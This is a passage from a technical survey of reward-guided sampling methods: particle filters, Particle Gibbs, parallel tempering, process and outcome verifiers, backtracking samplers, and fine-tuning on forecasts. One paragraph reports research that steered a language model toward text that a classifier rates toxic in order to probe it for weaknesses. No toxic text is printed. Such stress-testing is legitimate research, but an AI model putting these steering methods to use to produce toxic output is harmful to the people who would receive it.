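The first term is the particle error, the only term that depends on the number of particles, K. It halves when K quadruples. The starting error arises because generation begins from standard noise instead of the exact distribution of fully noised data. Inside the sum, which runs over the resampling stages, h is the size of the numerical time step, n_k is the network's error, and g_k is the error in the potentials, the factors that weight the particles. F_k measures how much of an error at stage k lasts until the end.

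They illustrate the bound with a two-dimensional mixture of four bell curves, conditioned on a noisy measurement of one coordinate. They estimated the probability of a region around one group of outputs, whose exact value is known. With exact denoising steps, the error in the estimate kept falling at about the expected rate as they added particles. With ordinary approximate steps, it levelled off. Deliberately making the network inaccurate added further error, which more particles did not remove.

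They also disturbed a single step and left the rest exact. Earlier disturbances changed the final result less, although the pattern was less regular in a 50-dimensional version. The effect can fade because later random steps let particles move between groups. Particles can't do this in the A and B example, so its early loss lasts.

The bound is compatible with the theorem of Wu and colleagues, in which the weighted outputs converge to the target however poor the forecasts are, partly because the two results use different targets. Wu and colleagues' theorem concerns the distribution that a given network and sampler define, whereas Strasman and colleagues measure the distance to the tilted distribution of the real data. Errors in the network, the time steps and the starting noise therefore count only in Strasman and colleagues' bound.

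The other difference is that Strasman and colleagues accept as the ideal any of the many sequences of potentials that lead to the same target. A bad forecast therefore need not contribute to g_k if its effect cancels by the end. The error remains if the effect does not cancel, for example because a method omits or clips the final weight.

Practitioners cannot use the bound to choose the number of particles. It requires potentials with an upper limit and a network that behaves well far from the data, and its constants are unknown for large image models. But it suggests a simple check. If doubling the number of particles several times no longer changes the results, the remaining error probably lies in the model, the time steps or the weights.

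### Overconfident early scores

Both images and proteins become less varied under the max potential, which is one sign of a narrowing population. Kim and colleagues also include near-identical images from a particle method in their comparison for LiDAR.

Giannone and colleagues looked for the cause in experiments on mathematical reasoning. Their particles are partial solutions by a language model, and a *process reward model* scores each solution after every step. For 128 problems from the MATH500 benchmark, they stopped the solutions at 1,000 tokens and compared the scores with the estimated probability that the full solution would be correct. The scores were consistently too high, and the overestimate was larger with a weaker process reward model.

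Exaggerated scores don't necessarily cause harm, because resampling depends only on the ratios between scores. If every score were 50% too high, the same particles would survive. The harm comes from early differences in score that the particles' real prospects don't justify.

The basic version of the filter makes these gaps worse because it weights each particle by its full score at every step, not by the change since the previous step. A particle that keeps scoring 0.9 gains a factor of 1.5 per step over one that keeps scoring 0.6, which compounds to about 58 after ten steps. No final weight corrects for counting the scores repeatedly, so part of the damage is a bias that would remain even with infinitely many particles.

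Success rates were higher in runs with a larger effective sample size, but the larger sample size may not have caused the success. An easy problem may produce both correct answers and similar scores, which raise the effective sample size.

### Slowing the selection down

The mildest remedy is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, often half the number of particles. Until then, the method multiplies each particle's weights together, so the target stays the same, but it keeps extending particles it would otherwise have dropped. If it never resamples, it becomes a weighted form of best-of-N. At a high reward strength, the threshold may make little difference because the first weights can already push the effective sample size below it, as in the λ = 10 example.

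Pani and colleagues apply a gradually rising factor to the forecast reward. This *tempering* also slows early selection, but it weakens steering early on, when an image's composition is easiest to change.

Giannone and colleagues flatten the weights only when the population is in trouble. During the first half of a run, *Entropic Particle Filtering* checks whether the effective sample size has fallen below half the number of particles. If so, it raises every weight to the power 1/τ, where

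τ = max(1, (K/ESS) · (1 − i/I)),

i is the current step and I the maximum number of steps. Suppose four particles have weights of 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The effective sample size is 1.08, so near the start τ is about 3.7. Flattening reduces the leading particle's share from 96% to 52% and raises the effective sample size to 2.9.

The method was tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five runs and over populations of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles.

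| Model | AIME 2024, ordinary filter | AIME 2024, entropic filter | AIME 2025, ordinary filter | AIME 2025, entropic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.2 | 11.4 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4 | 25.0 | 18.6 | 20.8 |

The entropic filter did better in six of the eight comparisons. The largest gain was 5.3 percentage points, or between one and two problems out of 30.

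The paper states that the advantage is greatest with few particles, but its detailed results don't clearly support this. For Qwen2.5-7B on the 2025 problems, the gain was 4 points with two particles and 13 with 32. With two particles, the mechanism should hardly ever act, because the effective sample size can't fall below 1, which is half the number of particles.

An optional look-ahead extends each particle by a trial step, multiplies the particle's weight by the trial step's score, and then discards the trial step. On AIME 2024 with the 1.5B model, eight particles with look-ahead did about as well as 32 without it.

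The entropic filter without look-ahead took 37% longer than the ordinary filter with 32 particles, and 2.3 times as long as best-of-N. It also changes the target distribution, because it flattens the weights and never corrects for the flattening. An exact version would resample by the flattened weights and keep the leftover factor in each survivor's weight. The paper acknowledges that flattening also doesn't help when the process reward model consistently scores wrong solutions above correct ones.

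A follow-up, *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026), replaces the process reward model with the language model's own uncertainty about its next tokens. That score has no fixed range, so one particle could easily take all the weight. The method therefore subtracts the population's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation before computing the weights. If one of four particles then scores higher than the other three, which are tied, it gets 77% of the weight, however large its lead. This prevents total collapse, but a meaningless difference of 0.001 can count as much as a decisive one.

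### Running the filter again

A state that dies out in one run may survive in the next. *Particle Gibbs* uses this fact by running the filter repeatedly and carrying one result forward each time. Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models with Particle Gibbs Sampling*, apply it to text as follows:

1. Generate one text and keep its complete path, from the all-blank start to the finished text, as a reference.
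2. Start K − 1 new particles and run the filter with the reference path as the last particle. Resampling may copy the reference but can't remove it.
3. Pick one of the resulting paths at random as the new reference, and return to step 2.

In theory, the references converge to the target as the number of rounds grows, even with only two particles, provided the model is perfect and the denoising steps are fine enough. Corenflos and colleagues' method, described earlier, uses the same kind of filter for images.

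Dang and colleagues tested whether it is better to use computation for more rounds or more particles. They probed a model for weaknesses by steering it towards text that a classifier labels toxic. One round of 32 particles succeeded 90.3% of the time, two rounds of 16 succeeded 93.6%, and four rounds of eight succeeded 91.7%. With twice the computation, the success rates for one, two and four rounds rose to 96.3%, 97.0% and 97.6%. At low budgets, a single round with as many particles as possible was usually best.

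The paper's headline comparison shows a much larger gap. With 16 times the computation of one unsteered text, the complete method reached 91.7% on the same task, compared with 37.7% for Feynman–Kac steering and 14.0% for best-of-N. But the complete method also forecasts each ending from its most likely completion instead of a random one, and its generator can blank out words and rewrite them. Most of the gap probably comes from these changes, since repetition added only one to three points in the direct test.

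With four particles, extra rounds made the steering more successful without making the text less fluent, as measured by another language model. Extra particles also improved the steering but made the text less fluent.

The main drawback is time, because each round has to wait for the previous one. Progress can also slow if most early ancestors die out in every round, because the new path then often shares its early steps with the old one. A variant called *ancestor sampling* lets the later part of the reference path attach to a different particle's past. It consistently did better than the basic version, and its advantage grew with the number of rounds.

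### Better starting particles

Sometimes none of the starting candidates is worth keeping. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) considers the case where only a small fraction ε of starting noises appear to lead to the region of high reward. It proves that, if the gap in reward between that region and the rest is large enough, the KL divergence between the ideal starting distribution and ordinary noise grows at least in proportion to log(1/ε). The number of particles required can grow exponentially with that divergence. If one noise in 1,000 leads to the region, four particles have a 0.4% chance of including such a noise.

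Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Ψ-Sampler*, therefore spend half the computation on choosing the starting noise. They sample it from a distribution proportional to

p(x_T) · exp(λr(x̂_0)),

where p(x_T) is the ordinary noise distribution and x̂_0 is the denoised estimate at x_T. The Twisted Diffusion Sampler aims at the same distribution when it first resamples, but it can choose only among the few noises it happened to draw.

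Ψ-Sampler instead changes one noise image gradually. Each proposal is

x′ = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) · (z + (√δ/2) · λ∇r(x̂_0)),

where z is fresh noise, δ is a step size and ρ = (1 − δ/4)/(1 + δ/4). At their setting of δ = 0.5, a proposal keeps about 78% of the old noise. An accept-or-reject rule then corrects the probabilities.

This formula suits large images because, without a reward, standard noise is still standard noise after the formula is applied. The FLUX image model starts from 65,536 random numbers, and at that size a standard gradient-based sampler must take tiny steps or almost all its proposals are rejected. The method uses widely spaced images from the resulting chain as its starting particles.

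A chain that moves gradually can still get stuck. If it has reached a noise that places two of four objects correctly, every small change may make the result worse, even though a much better arrangement exists elsewhere. Oh and colleagues address this with *parallel tempering*, which runs several chains at different reward strengths, such as λ, λ/2, λ/4 and λ/8 in one of their examples. The chains with lower strengths move around freely, and the chain with the highest strength refines the noises they reach.

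Every few steps, neighbouring chains may swap their images. If the chains have reward strengths λ_1 > λ_2 and their images have forecast rewards r_1 and r_2, the swap takes place with probability

min(1, exp[(λ_1 − λ_2)(r_2 − r_1)]).

A better image in the weaker chain always moves to the stronger one. With strengths of 10 and 5, a swap that gives the stronger chain an image worse by 0.5 happens only 8% of the time. The final particles come only from the strongest chain, so most of the computation in this stage goes to chains whose current images the method discards.

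Both studies tested versions of FLUX with a budget of 1,000 evaluations. The tasks were to place objects in given boxes and to draw a given number of objects. Ψ-Sampler used 20 particles in the main run, while the methods that start from ordinary noise used 40. In the table, overlap is measured with an object detector that was not used for steering, but count error is measured with the same model that guided the steering.

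| Method | Overlap, Yoon and colleagues (higher is better) | Overlap, Oh and colleagues | Count error, Yoon and colleagues (lower is better) | Count error, Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted Diffusion Sampler | 0.402 | 0.348 | 1.80 | 2.08 |
| DAS, a tempered version | 0.342 | 0.299 | 1.15 | 1.79 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 0.471 | 0.325 | 0.85 | 2.41 |
| Best of four separate chains | – | 0.355 | – | 1.61 |
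| Parallel tempering | – | 0.366 | – | 1.34 |

In its developers' tests, Ψ-Sampler clearly beat the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, but it did worse on both tasks in Oh and colleagues' tests. The benefit of better starting noise may therefore depend heavily on the prompts or settings. In both studies, tempering improved counting but worsened placement.

Yoon and colleagues also tried drawing many noise samples and keeping those with the best forecasts. This raised the overlap to 0.427 and cut the count error to 1.08, achieving a substantial part of the improvement without a gradient-based chain.

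Parallel tempering helped most with difficult counting prompts, where its error was 1.73, compared with 4.18 for Ψ-Sampler. On simple counting prompts, Ψ-Sampler had a lower error than parallel tempering, 0.64 compared with 0.96. On difficult placement prompts, the Twisted Diffusion Sampler had the highest overlap, 0.287 compared with 0.274 for parallel tempering. Each of these groups has only 20 or 30 prompts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

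Both methods need a differentiable reward and a denoised estimate that is informative at pure noise. In an ordinary diffusion model, that estimate is nearly the same for every starting noise, so it barely helps distinguish good starting noise from bad. Yoon and colleagues point out that newer models distilled to generate in a few steps give clearer early estimates, which makes searching for good starting noise more practical.

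## Scoring half-written text and reasoning

A language model has no equivalent of the denoised estimate, because it predicts only the next token and complete texts can't be usefully averaged.

Steering methods for text therefore either finish the text several times or train a separate model to predict how it will turn out. Sampling eight completions after every 50 tokens of a 1,000-token solution takes 76,000 extra tokens. Most methods train a predictor instead, and their performance depends heavily on what exactly it has learned to predict.

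### Three scores for the same fragment

People use "the score of a partial text" for three different quantities:

- *The reward of the fragment as it stands* comes from running the ordinary reward procedure on the unfinished text.
- *The probability of eventual success* is the chance that the generator, continuing from here, reaches a correct answer. A model that estimates it is an *outcome value model*.
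- *The correctness of the steps so far* ignores the future. A model that estimates it is a *process reward model*.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, train an outcome value model and a process reward model. For the outcome value model, the generator writes 50 or 100 solutions to each training problem, and each solution is labelled 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Minimising squared error then pushes the model's prediction towards the average label, which is the probability of success. The process reward model instead needs a label for every step.

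Suppose a weak generator has to compute 17 × 24 and gets it right 60% of the time. The success probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Partial solution | Reward as it stands | Steps correct so far? | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need the product of 17 and 24." | 0 | Yes | 60% |
| "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4" | 0 | Yes | 95% |
| "17 × 20 = 350, and we add 17 × 4" | 0 | No | 10% |

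An answer checker gives all three fragments zero. A process reward model distinguishes the last from the others, but its scoring gives no basis for ranking the second above the first. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how a model can restate the problem or list its constraints and score highly for correctness without getting closer to a solution.

The success probability, P, is the most useful of the three for steering. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the soft value is (1/λ) log(1 + P(e^λ − 1)), where λ is the reward strength. This rises with P, so the soft value and the success probability rank partial solutions in the same order for any λ.

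In practice, the names overlap. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) uses "process reward model" for any score of an intermediate step, whether the score is meant to estimate the chance of a right answer or the correctness of the steps. A model's training labels are a better guide to what it estimates than its name is.

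Some methods combine a score that takes little compute with one that takes more. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) weights particles only by the rewards their text has collected so far. It uses rollouts only for low-scoring duplicates, to decide whether to accept a proposed rewrite of the ending. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8% of the HumanEval programming problems and 78.4% of the MATH500 mathematics problems. It beat the same model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without changing the model's weights.

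### What a reward model learns about fragments

Reward models for chat usually learn from pairs of complete responses, one of which a person preferred. Training minimises

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Some steering methods then use the trained model to score a half-written response with each candidate next token.

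Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on complete texts can give fragments any scores and still fit its training data perfectly, because the loss contains no term for fragments. For example, the model could give every fragment zero and the full reward only once the last token is in place. Steering by it would then leave every token but the last unchanged. Real networks generalise, so their fragment scores may well be sensible, but the training doesn't ensure this.

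The paper's remedy is to train on fragments too. It cuts both responses in a pair to the same length and assumes that the preferred response also has the preferred beginning. With unlimited data, the difference between two fragment scores then gives the probability that a dataset response that starts the first way beats one that starts the second way. This forecast reflects how the dataset's writers continued such openings, and the model being steered may continue them quite differently.

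These scores are also not guaranteed to satisfy the soft Bellman recursion, which exact steering relies on. Rashid and colleagues show that their next-token rule is proportional to a ratio of two reward-tilted distributions, one over fragments of length i and one over fragments of length i − 1, so the finished text does not come from a single tilted distribution. In their tests, the method still beat earlier token-level steering methods and roughly matched fine-tuning the whole language model.

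In a follow-up, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) also criticise training on fragments. Suppose a dataset has three comparisons. In one, the best response beats a mediocre one. In each of the other two, the mediocre response beats a different bad response that begins exactly like the best one. The shared opening wins only one comparison out of three, so it scores below the mediocre response's opening, even though the best response begins with it.

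The paper makes a similar objection to expected reward. If the model continues one opening to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always to a reward of 4, their expected rewards are 0 and 4, so the opening that can reach the best ending again scores lower.

As with states A and B earlier, the right ranking depends on the reward strength. The soft value ranks the risky opening first when λ is above about 0.34 and the safe one first below that.

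The follow-up instead trains the score of a fragment to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions, and therefore the reward of its best possible ending. This is the limit of the soft value as λ grows without bound. It does not depend on how likely the best ending is, which is a serious drawback for free text, where almost any bad opening could be followed by a retraction and a perfect answer. The new model's clearest advantage is speed, because it scores every possible next token in one call. This cut the average generation time on a summarisation task from 19.4 to 2.99 seconds.

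### Learning a twisting function for text

Zhao and colleagues begin with what a partial text's score has to achieve for Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) to work well. At each position i, the twisting function ψ_i should satisfy

p(s_{1:i}) · ψ_i(s_{1:i}) ∝ p*(s_{1:i}),

where s_{1:i} is the first i tokens and p*(s_{1:i}) is the share of texts in the reward-tilted distribution that open this way. If 2% of a model's ordinary stories and 10% of the target stories begin with "The knife", the twist for that opening should be 5, up to a constant shared by all openings of that length.

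Their *contrastive twist learning* fits this condition directly. For each position, it minimises the KL divergence from the target's share of openings to the share implied by the current twist. A training step changes the twist's parameters θ in the direction

E_target[∇_θ log ψ_i] − E_twist[∇_θ log ψ_i].

The first average is over openings of target texts, and the second is over openings that the current twist favours. Kim, Yoon and colleagues use the same contrast for discrete diffusion. The twist stops changing when the two groups match. This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises a low score for an opening that is common in target texts. Zhao and colleagues chose it to make errors at early positions less likely to eliminate promising texts.

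Target texts are hard to obtain, since producing them is the purpose of the method. If the base model produces them often enough, the method can sample from it and keep the suitable texts. Otherwise, it runs SMC with the current twist and weights the finished texts by their true rewards. Each finished text provides a training example for every position.

Text has an advantage over images because its vocabulary is finite, so a network can output the twist for every possible next token and compute the best one-step proposal exactly. When Zhao and colleagues used this proposal to generate toxic stories, resampling made no noticeable difference because the proposal already took the forecast into account.

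They also provide a test of whether a sampler is reaching its target. Each SMC run yields an estimate Ẑ of the normalising constant Z, obtained by multiplying together the average weights from each step. Ẑ is unbiased, so the average of its logarithm is too low. If someone plants one exact target sample among the particles and protects it during resampling, the average is too high instead:

E[log Ẑ] ≤ log Z ≤ E_planted[log Ẑ].

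The gap between the two bounds is at least as large as the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the sampler's output and the target. A small gap therefore proves that the sampler is accurate.

The upper bound reveals a failure that the lower bound can miss. Suppose the target is split evenly between two kinds of text, and the particles never reach the second kind. Every run then gives an estimate of about half the true Z, and the estimates look reliable because they agree. But about half of the planted samples are of the missing kind, and their very large weights raise the upper bound.

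The difficulty is getting an exact sample, which could take hundreds of thousands of attempts for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Exact samples are easier to get for filling in missing text, because if a model writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample of the openings that lead to the last 10.

Zhao and colleagues used the bounds to compare training methods on GPT2-Medium and a 33-million-parameter story model, both tiny by current standards. For generating reviews with a chosen sentiment, contrastive learning came closest to the target by divergence in both directions. For filling in missing text, where there were many exact samples, training the proposal directly on those samples was clearly better, with divergences of 13.3 and 4.9 compared with 23.9 and 8.9.

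### When search discards every good attempt

Many reasoning methods score partial solutions, keep the highest-scoring ones, and discard the rest. In *step-level beam search*, the generator extends each of b partial solutions in several ways, a verifier (a model that scores solutions) ranks all the candidates, and only the top b continue.

Yu and colleagues compared this with repeated sampling, which writes b solutions independently without scoring fragments. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems at five difficulty levels. The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, on MATH with DeepSeekMath 7B.

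| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search did better with one solution but worse with 32, and its disadvantage was generally larger on harder and less familiar problems, where search should be most useful. The same reversal occurred on GSM8K and with a second generator, Mistral 7B. Search did worse despite using more computation. It generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy step labels contributed to the process model's poor results.

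To find the cause, they examined failed searches that used the value model and kept 8 of 64 candidates. They completed each candidate 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the verifier discarded every valid candidate at some step. In the rest, the generator failed to produce a valid candidate at some step.

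These labels are imperfect. A candidate with a 5% chance of success has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so some candidates that the verifier kept may have been valid after all.

Coverage also favours repeated sampling. One correct solution among 32 is valuable if a proof checker or software tests can identify it, but much of the advantage may disappear if the same imperfect verifier has to choose the final answer.

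Joo and Klabjan attribute the failures to picking the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose only one candidate can still succeed, and its true score is one standard deviation of the noise above that of the dead ends. That candidate gets the top score 76% of the time against one dead end, 39% against seven and 11% against 63. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that selection failed most often when valid candidates were scarce.

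Independent noise cannot be the whole explanation, though. If it were, a larger pool with the same proportion of valid candidates would help: a valid candidate would get the top score 39% of the time with one valid among eight, and 57% of the time with eight valid among 64. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a larger pool brought little improvement and sometimes did harm. The verifier was probably making the same mistake on many similar candidates, which a larger pool doesn't average out.

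Several remedies make the selection less strict:

- Yu and colleagues drew candidates at random with probabilities based on their scores, which made selection keep a valid candidate up to 12 percentage points more often. Finishing each candidate once and scoring the result with the same verifier also helped, and it worked best when they ignored the fragment's own score.
- Joo and Klabjan keep a set of candidates that balances high scores with variety. This improved search by 17% to 35% on average and gave the best result in 14 of 16 settings.
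- Fadeeva and colleagues accept each proposed step with a probability equal to its correctness score times its predicted chance of success, or a power of that product. They repeat this to write several solutions and take a vote on the answer. Their average accuracy was higher than that of the methods they compared against.

The last rule approximates an exact formula whose second factor covers only future steps. Fadeeva and colleagues train their predictor on whether continuations reach the right final answer, so its predictions also reflect past mistakes, and multiplying the two factors partly counts those mistakes twice.

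The generators in Yu and colleagues' study date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current models. The study also didn't test larger verifiers or more training data. A search found no 2026 replication on frontier models, and Fadeeva and colleagues' generators have only 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. A stronger generator produces more valid candidates on the same problems, which should make selection easier, but people also give stronger models harder problems. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) still lists reward quality and computation as the two main bottlenecks, and notes a persistent gap between learned process reward models and perfect verifiers.

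### Small errors over many steps

Sampling in proportion to the scores avoids the strict cut-off of beam search, but small errors can still add up. Suppose a text has 100 steps, the model goes left or right equally often at each step, and all endings are equally good. Steering should then change nothing. But suppose the verifier rates every partial text 5% too high if its latest step went left and 5% too low if it went right.

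A sampler that weights each next step by its score goes left with probability 0.525 instead of 0.5. After 100 steps, the path that always goes left is about 131 times (1.05^100) too likely, even though no score was more than 5% wrong.

Most runs are affected much less, because they mix left and right. The average run goes left 52.5 times instead of 50, with a standard deviation of about 5. The *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, is about 0.2. With 10,000 steps, it would be about 0.99, and the output distribution would barely overlap with the target.

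In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove that in a similar case the distance grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the number of steps, until it reaches a constant.

In the second example, the verifier's score for a partial text always ignores the latest token. All candidates for the next token therefore get the same score, and a step-by-step sampler behaves like the unsteered model. The scores are still useful because each one shows whether the *previous* token was a good choice, but a sampler has to be able to go back to use that information.

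SMC weights would correct the drift in the left-right example, but a sampler that writes a single text has no such weights.

### Going back a step

Rohatgi and colleagues' sampler, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), treats all partial texts as a tree and wanders through it. Let ψ(s) be the verifier's positive estimate of the average of exp(λr) over completions of s. At each move, VGB stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it picks a neighbour at random, using these weights:

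- ψ(s) for erasing the latest step
- p(s′ | s) · ψ(s′) for adding a step that leads to s′

At the empty text it can only add, and at a finished text it can only erase.

The correction works because each step's score affects moves in both directions. In the long run, the walk moves from s to s′ at a rate proportional to p(s′)ψ(s′), where p(s′) is the model's probability of writing everything up to s′. It moves back from s′ to s at the same rate. A finished text x has only one neighbour, so the walk visits it in proportion to p(x)ψ(x). If the score of finished texts is exact, this equals p(x)exp(λr(x)), the reward-tilted distribution. Errors in the scores of intermediate texts change how much time the walk spends at those texts, but don't change the proportions among the finished ones.

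In the 100-step example, when VGB moves from an unfinished text, it erases the last step 51.2% of the time if that step went left and 48.7% of the time if it went right. This small difference cancels the verifier's bias toward going left.

The guarantee requires the final reward to be exact and every intermediate score to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the ideal value. For a text of n steps, VGB then comes within a distance δ of the target after a number of moves proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to n²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ). The walk may stop at an unfinished text. It stops at a finished one with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)n), so the sampler may need many restarts, which brings the total to about n³ moves. A modified version needs about n², which for 100 steps is on the order of 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for ordinary generation.

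Learned verifiers are rarely accurate for every possible text. A second theorem requires only that the errors be moderate on average over target texts, and it does not require the exact final reward. Its guarantee is much weaker. With 100 steps, an average error of 5% and δ = 0.1, it guarantees that texts making up 90% of the target probability each keep at least 1/53,000 of their correct probability.

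The experiments are small. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model generated test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, and the outputs were about equally varied. To save time, the implementation stopped at the first finished text instead of after a fixed number of moves, so the theorem does not strictly apply to these results.

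*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a version of VGB that can blank out and refill tokens anywhere in a text, so it can repair an early mistake without erasing everything written since. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) covers continuous outputs, where errors in the verifier again affect the speed of convergence but not the target. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves strong guarantees for particle filtering under the same assumptions as VGB. With enough processors working in parallel, the running time grows in proportion to the text's length n instead of n².

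### How accurate the scores must be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure a verifier by its *Bellman error*. The Bellman error is the smallest ε for which, at every partial text s, the score ψ(s) and the average of ψ(s′) one step later differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε. A perfect verifier has ε = 0. Zhu and Lu also assume that no single step changes the score by more than a factor L.

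They prove three main results for a text of n steps:

- A single text sampled step by step is within a total variation distance of 2nε of the target.
- SMC with ordinary proposals is within a distance δ if it has at least L⁶n(1 + ε)^(6(n−1)) / (2δ) particles.
- In the worst case, any method that works only by sampling next steps and querying the verifier needs time growing at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2n/3) to get reasonably close.

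An approximate verifier therefore provably helps when its Bellman error is at most of order 1/n, where n is the length of the reasoning. The exponential factors then stay below a constant, and the required computation grows only polynomially with n. For reasoning ten times longer, this guarantee requires a tenth of the error at each step.

The first bound guarantees nothing once ε exceeds 1/(2n), because the distance can never exceed 1, but sampling can still work. In the 100-step example, ε is about 0.053 and the bound is above 10, while the actual distance is 0.2.

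The particle bound is also very conservative. For 100 steps, ε = 0.01, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, it requires about 12 million particles. It shows how the requirement grows with length but is unsuitable for choosing a population size.

Zhu and Lu also analyse a correction that repeatedly generates a complete text and accepts or rejects it by comparing its weight with that of the current text. Its computation grows with log(1/δ), where δ is the error, so reducing the error from 10% to 1% takes about twice as many repetitions. Their bound for SMC grows with 1/δ, so the same reduction requires ten times as many particles.

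The worst-case result is consistent with VGB's tolerance of a constant error at any length, because the two theories bound different errors. VGB requires every score to be within a constant factor of the truth. A constant Bellman error limits only the inconsistency between neighbouring scores, and if those inconsistencies are all in the same direction, an early score can be wrong by a factor of (1 + ε)^n. In the left-right example, the errors do not build up from one score to the next, so VGB can correct them.

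A developer can partly check the Bellman error without knowing the correct answers, by sampling several next steps from a partial text and comparing their average score with the text's own. But this check can't cover every partial text. A verifier's scores can also be perfectly consistent from step to step, with no Bellman error, and still give the wrong endings high scores. Exact sampling would then produce those endings. Only the final reward can rule this out. That reward can be exact for a proof that a computer checks, but for an essay it is usually a score from another learned model.

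## Training a model on intermediate judgments

Sequential Monte Carlo records how much each forecast has boosted a particle, so it can remove the boost at the end. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights without recording each forecast's effect. People normally run the fine-tuned model on its own, so no later weighting corrects what it learned from a wrong forecast.

Forecasts also become outdated during training, because an expected reward describes how the original model would finish an output, and the model being trained gradually comes to finish it differently. Guidance adjusts a single image a few dozen times, whereas training updates the model thousands of times, and every update can push it towards outputs that the forecast overrates.

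### Where the training signal comes from

If the reward procedure is differentiable, training can backpropagate the reward into the model's weights. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) describes ReFL, an early method from 2023 that applied the reward to the denoised estimate at various points in the run. This needs little memory, but the model learns from the reward of an average of the possible endings. DRaFT-K finishes the picture and backpropagates its actual reward through the last K denoising steps. That removes the forecast error, but the early steps, which decide the composition, get no direct signal. Backpropagating through the whole run gives them one, but it needs much more memory and the gradients can become unstable.

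Reinforcement learning generates outputs, scores them and makes the steps of high-scoring runs more probable, so it doesn't need a gradient of the reward. Uehara and colleagues note in their tutorial on fine-tuning that the standard algorithm, PPO, can do this without a value function, although one helps reduce noise.

The effect of an inaccurate value function V depends on how training uses it. When V serves as a *baseline*, training subtracts V(s) from the final reward and uses the difference to score the step taken from s. An inaccurate baseline makes training noisier but doesn't change the average update, because it shifts the score of every possible next step by the same amount and the probabilities of those steps must sum to one. If V replaces the final reward, its errors become part of what the model is trained to maximize.

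For masked diffusion models, Rector-Brooks, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Masked Discrete Diffusion Models via Discrete Denoising Posterior Prediction*, train the new model q to satisfy

log[q(x | s) / p(x | s)] = λ(r(x) − V(s))

for every partly masked sequence s and completion x, where p is the original model and V the soft value. The reward comes from a completed sequence, so V(s) is the only forecast. They estimate it by averaging exp(λr) over one-step completions, or train a second output of the network to predict it. If the estimate is too high, the equation asks for every completion of s to become less likely, which is impossible, and the squared-error loss settles on a compromise.

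### Finished outputs against forecasts in physics

Yuan and colleagues argue for training on the true final reward, which in their work is the negative squared violation of a physical equation. They mainly criticise PIDM, which trains on forecasts by penalising the denoised estimate at every noise level for violating the equation.

A correct denoised estimate should often violate the constraint, since the average of several valid solutions is generally not a solution. In the earlier example with endings at +1 and −1, the correct estimate is 0.4 when +1 has a 70% probability. A penalty that is zero only at +1 and −1 pushes the estimate towards +1. The sampler uses that estimate to take its next step, so the trained model will produce +1 too often.

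PIRF, a method by Yuan and colleagues, generates complete outputs and backpropagates their actual reward through the last step of an 80-step run, or the last two steps of a 20-step run. It updates only the network's high-resolution layers, because the reward compares neighbouring grid points, and averages the new weights with the old ones to limit drift. Fine-tuning took about 180,000 runs, or 15 hours on two A100 processors for the 80-step version.

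The table gives the average squared violation over 1,600 samples with 80 steps. CoCoGen guides generation with the denoised estimate and then corrects the finished output.

| | Darcy flow | Helmholtz equation | Kolmogorov flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.3 | 2.88 | 206 |
| PIDM | 14.2 | 1.33 | 135 |
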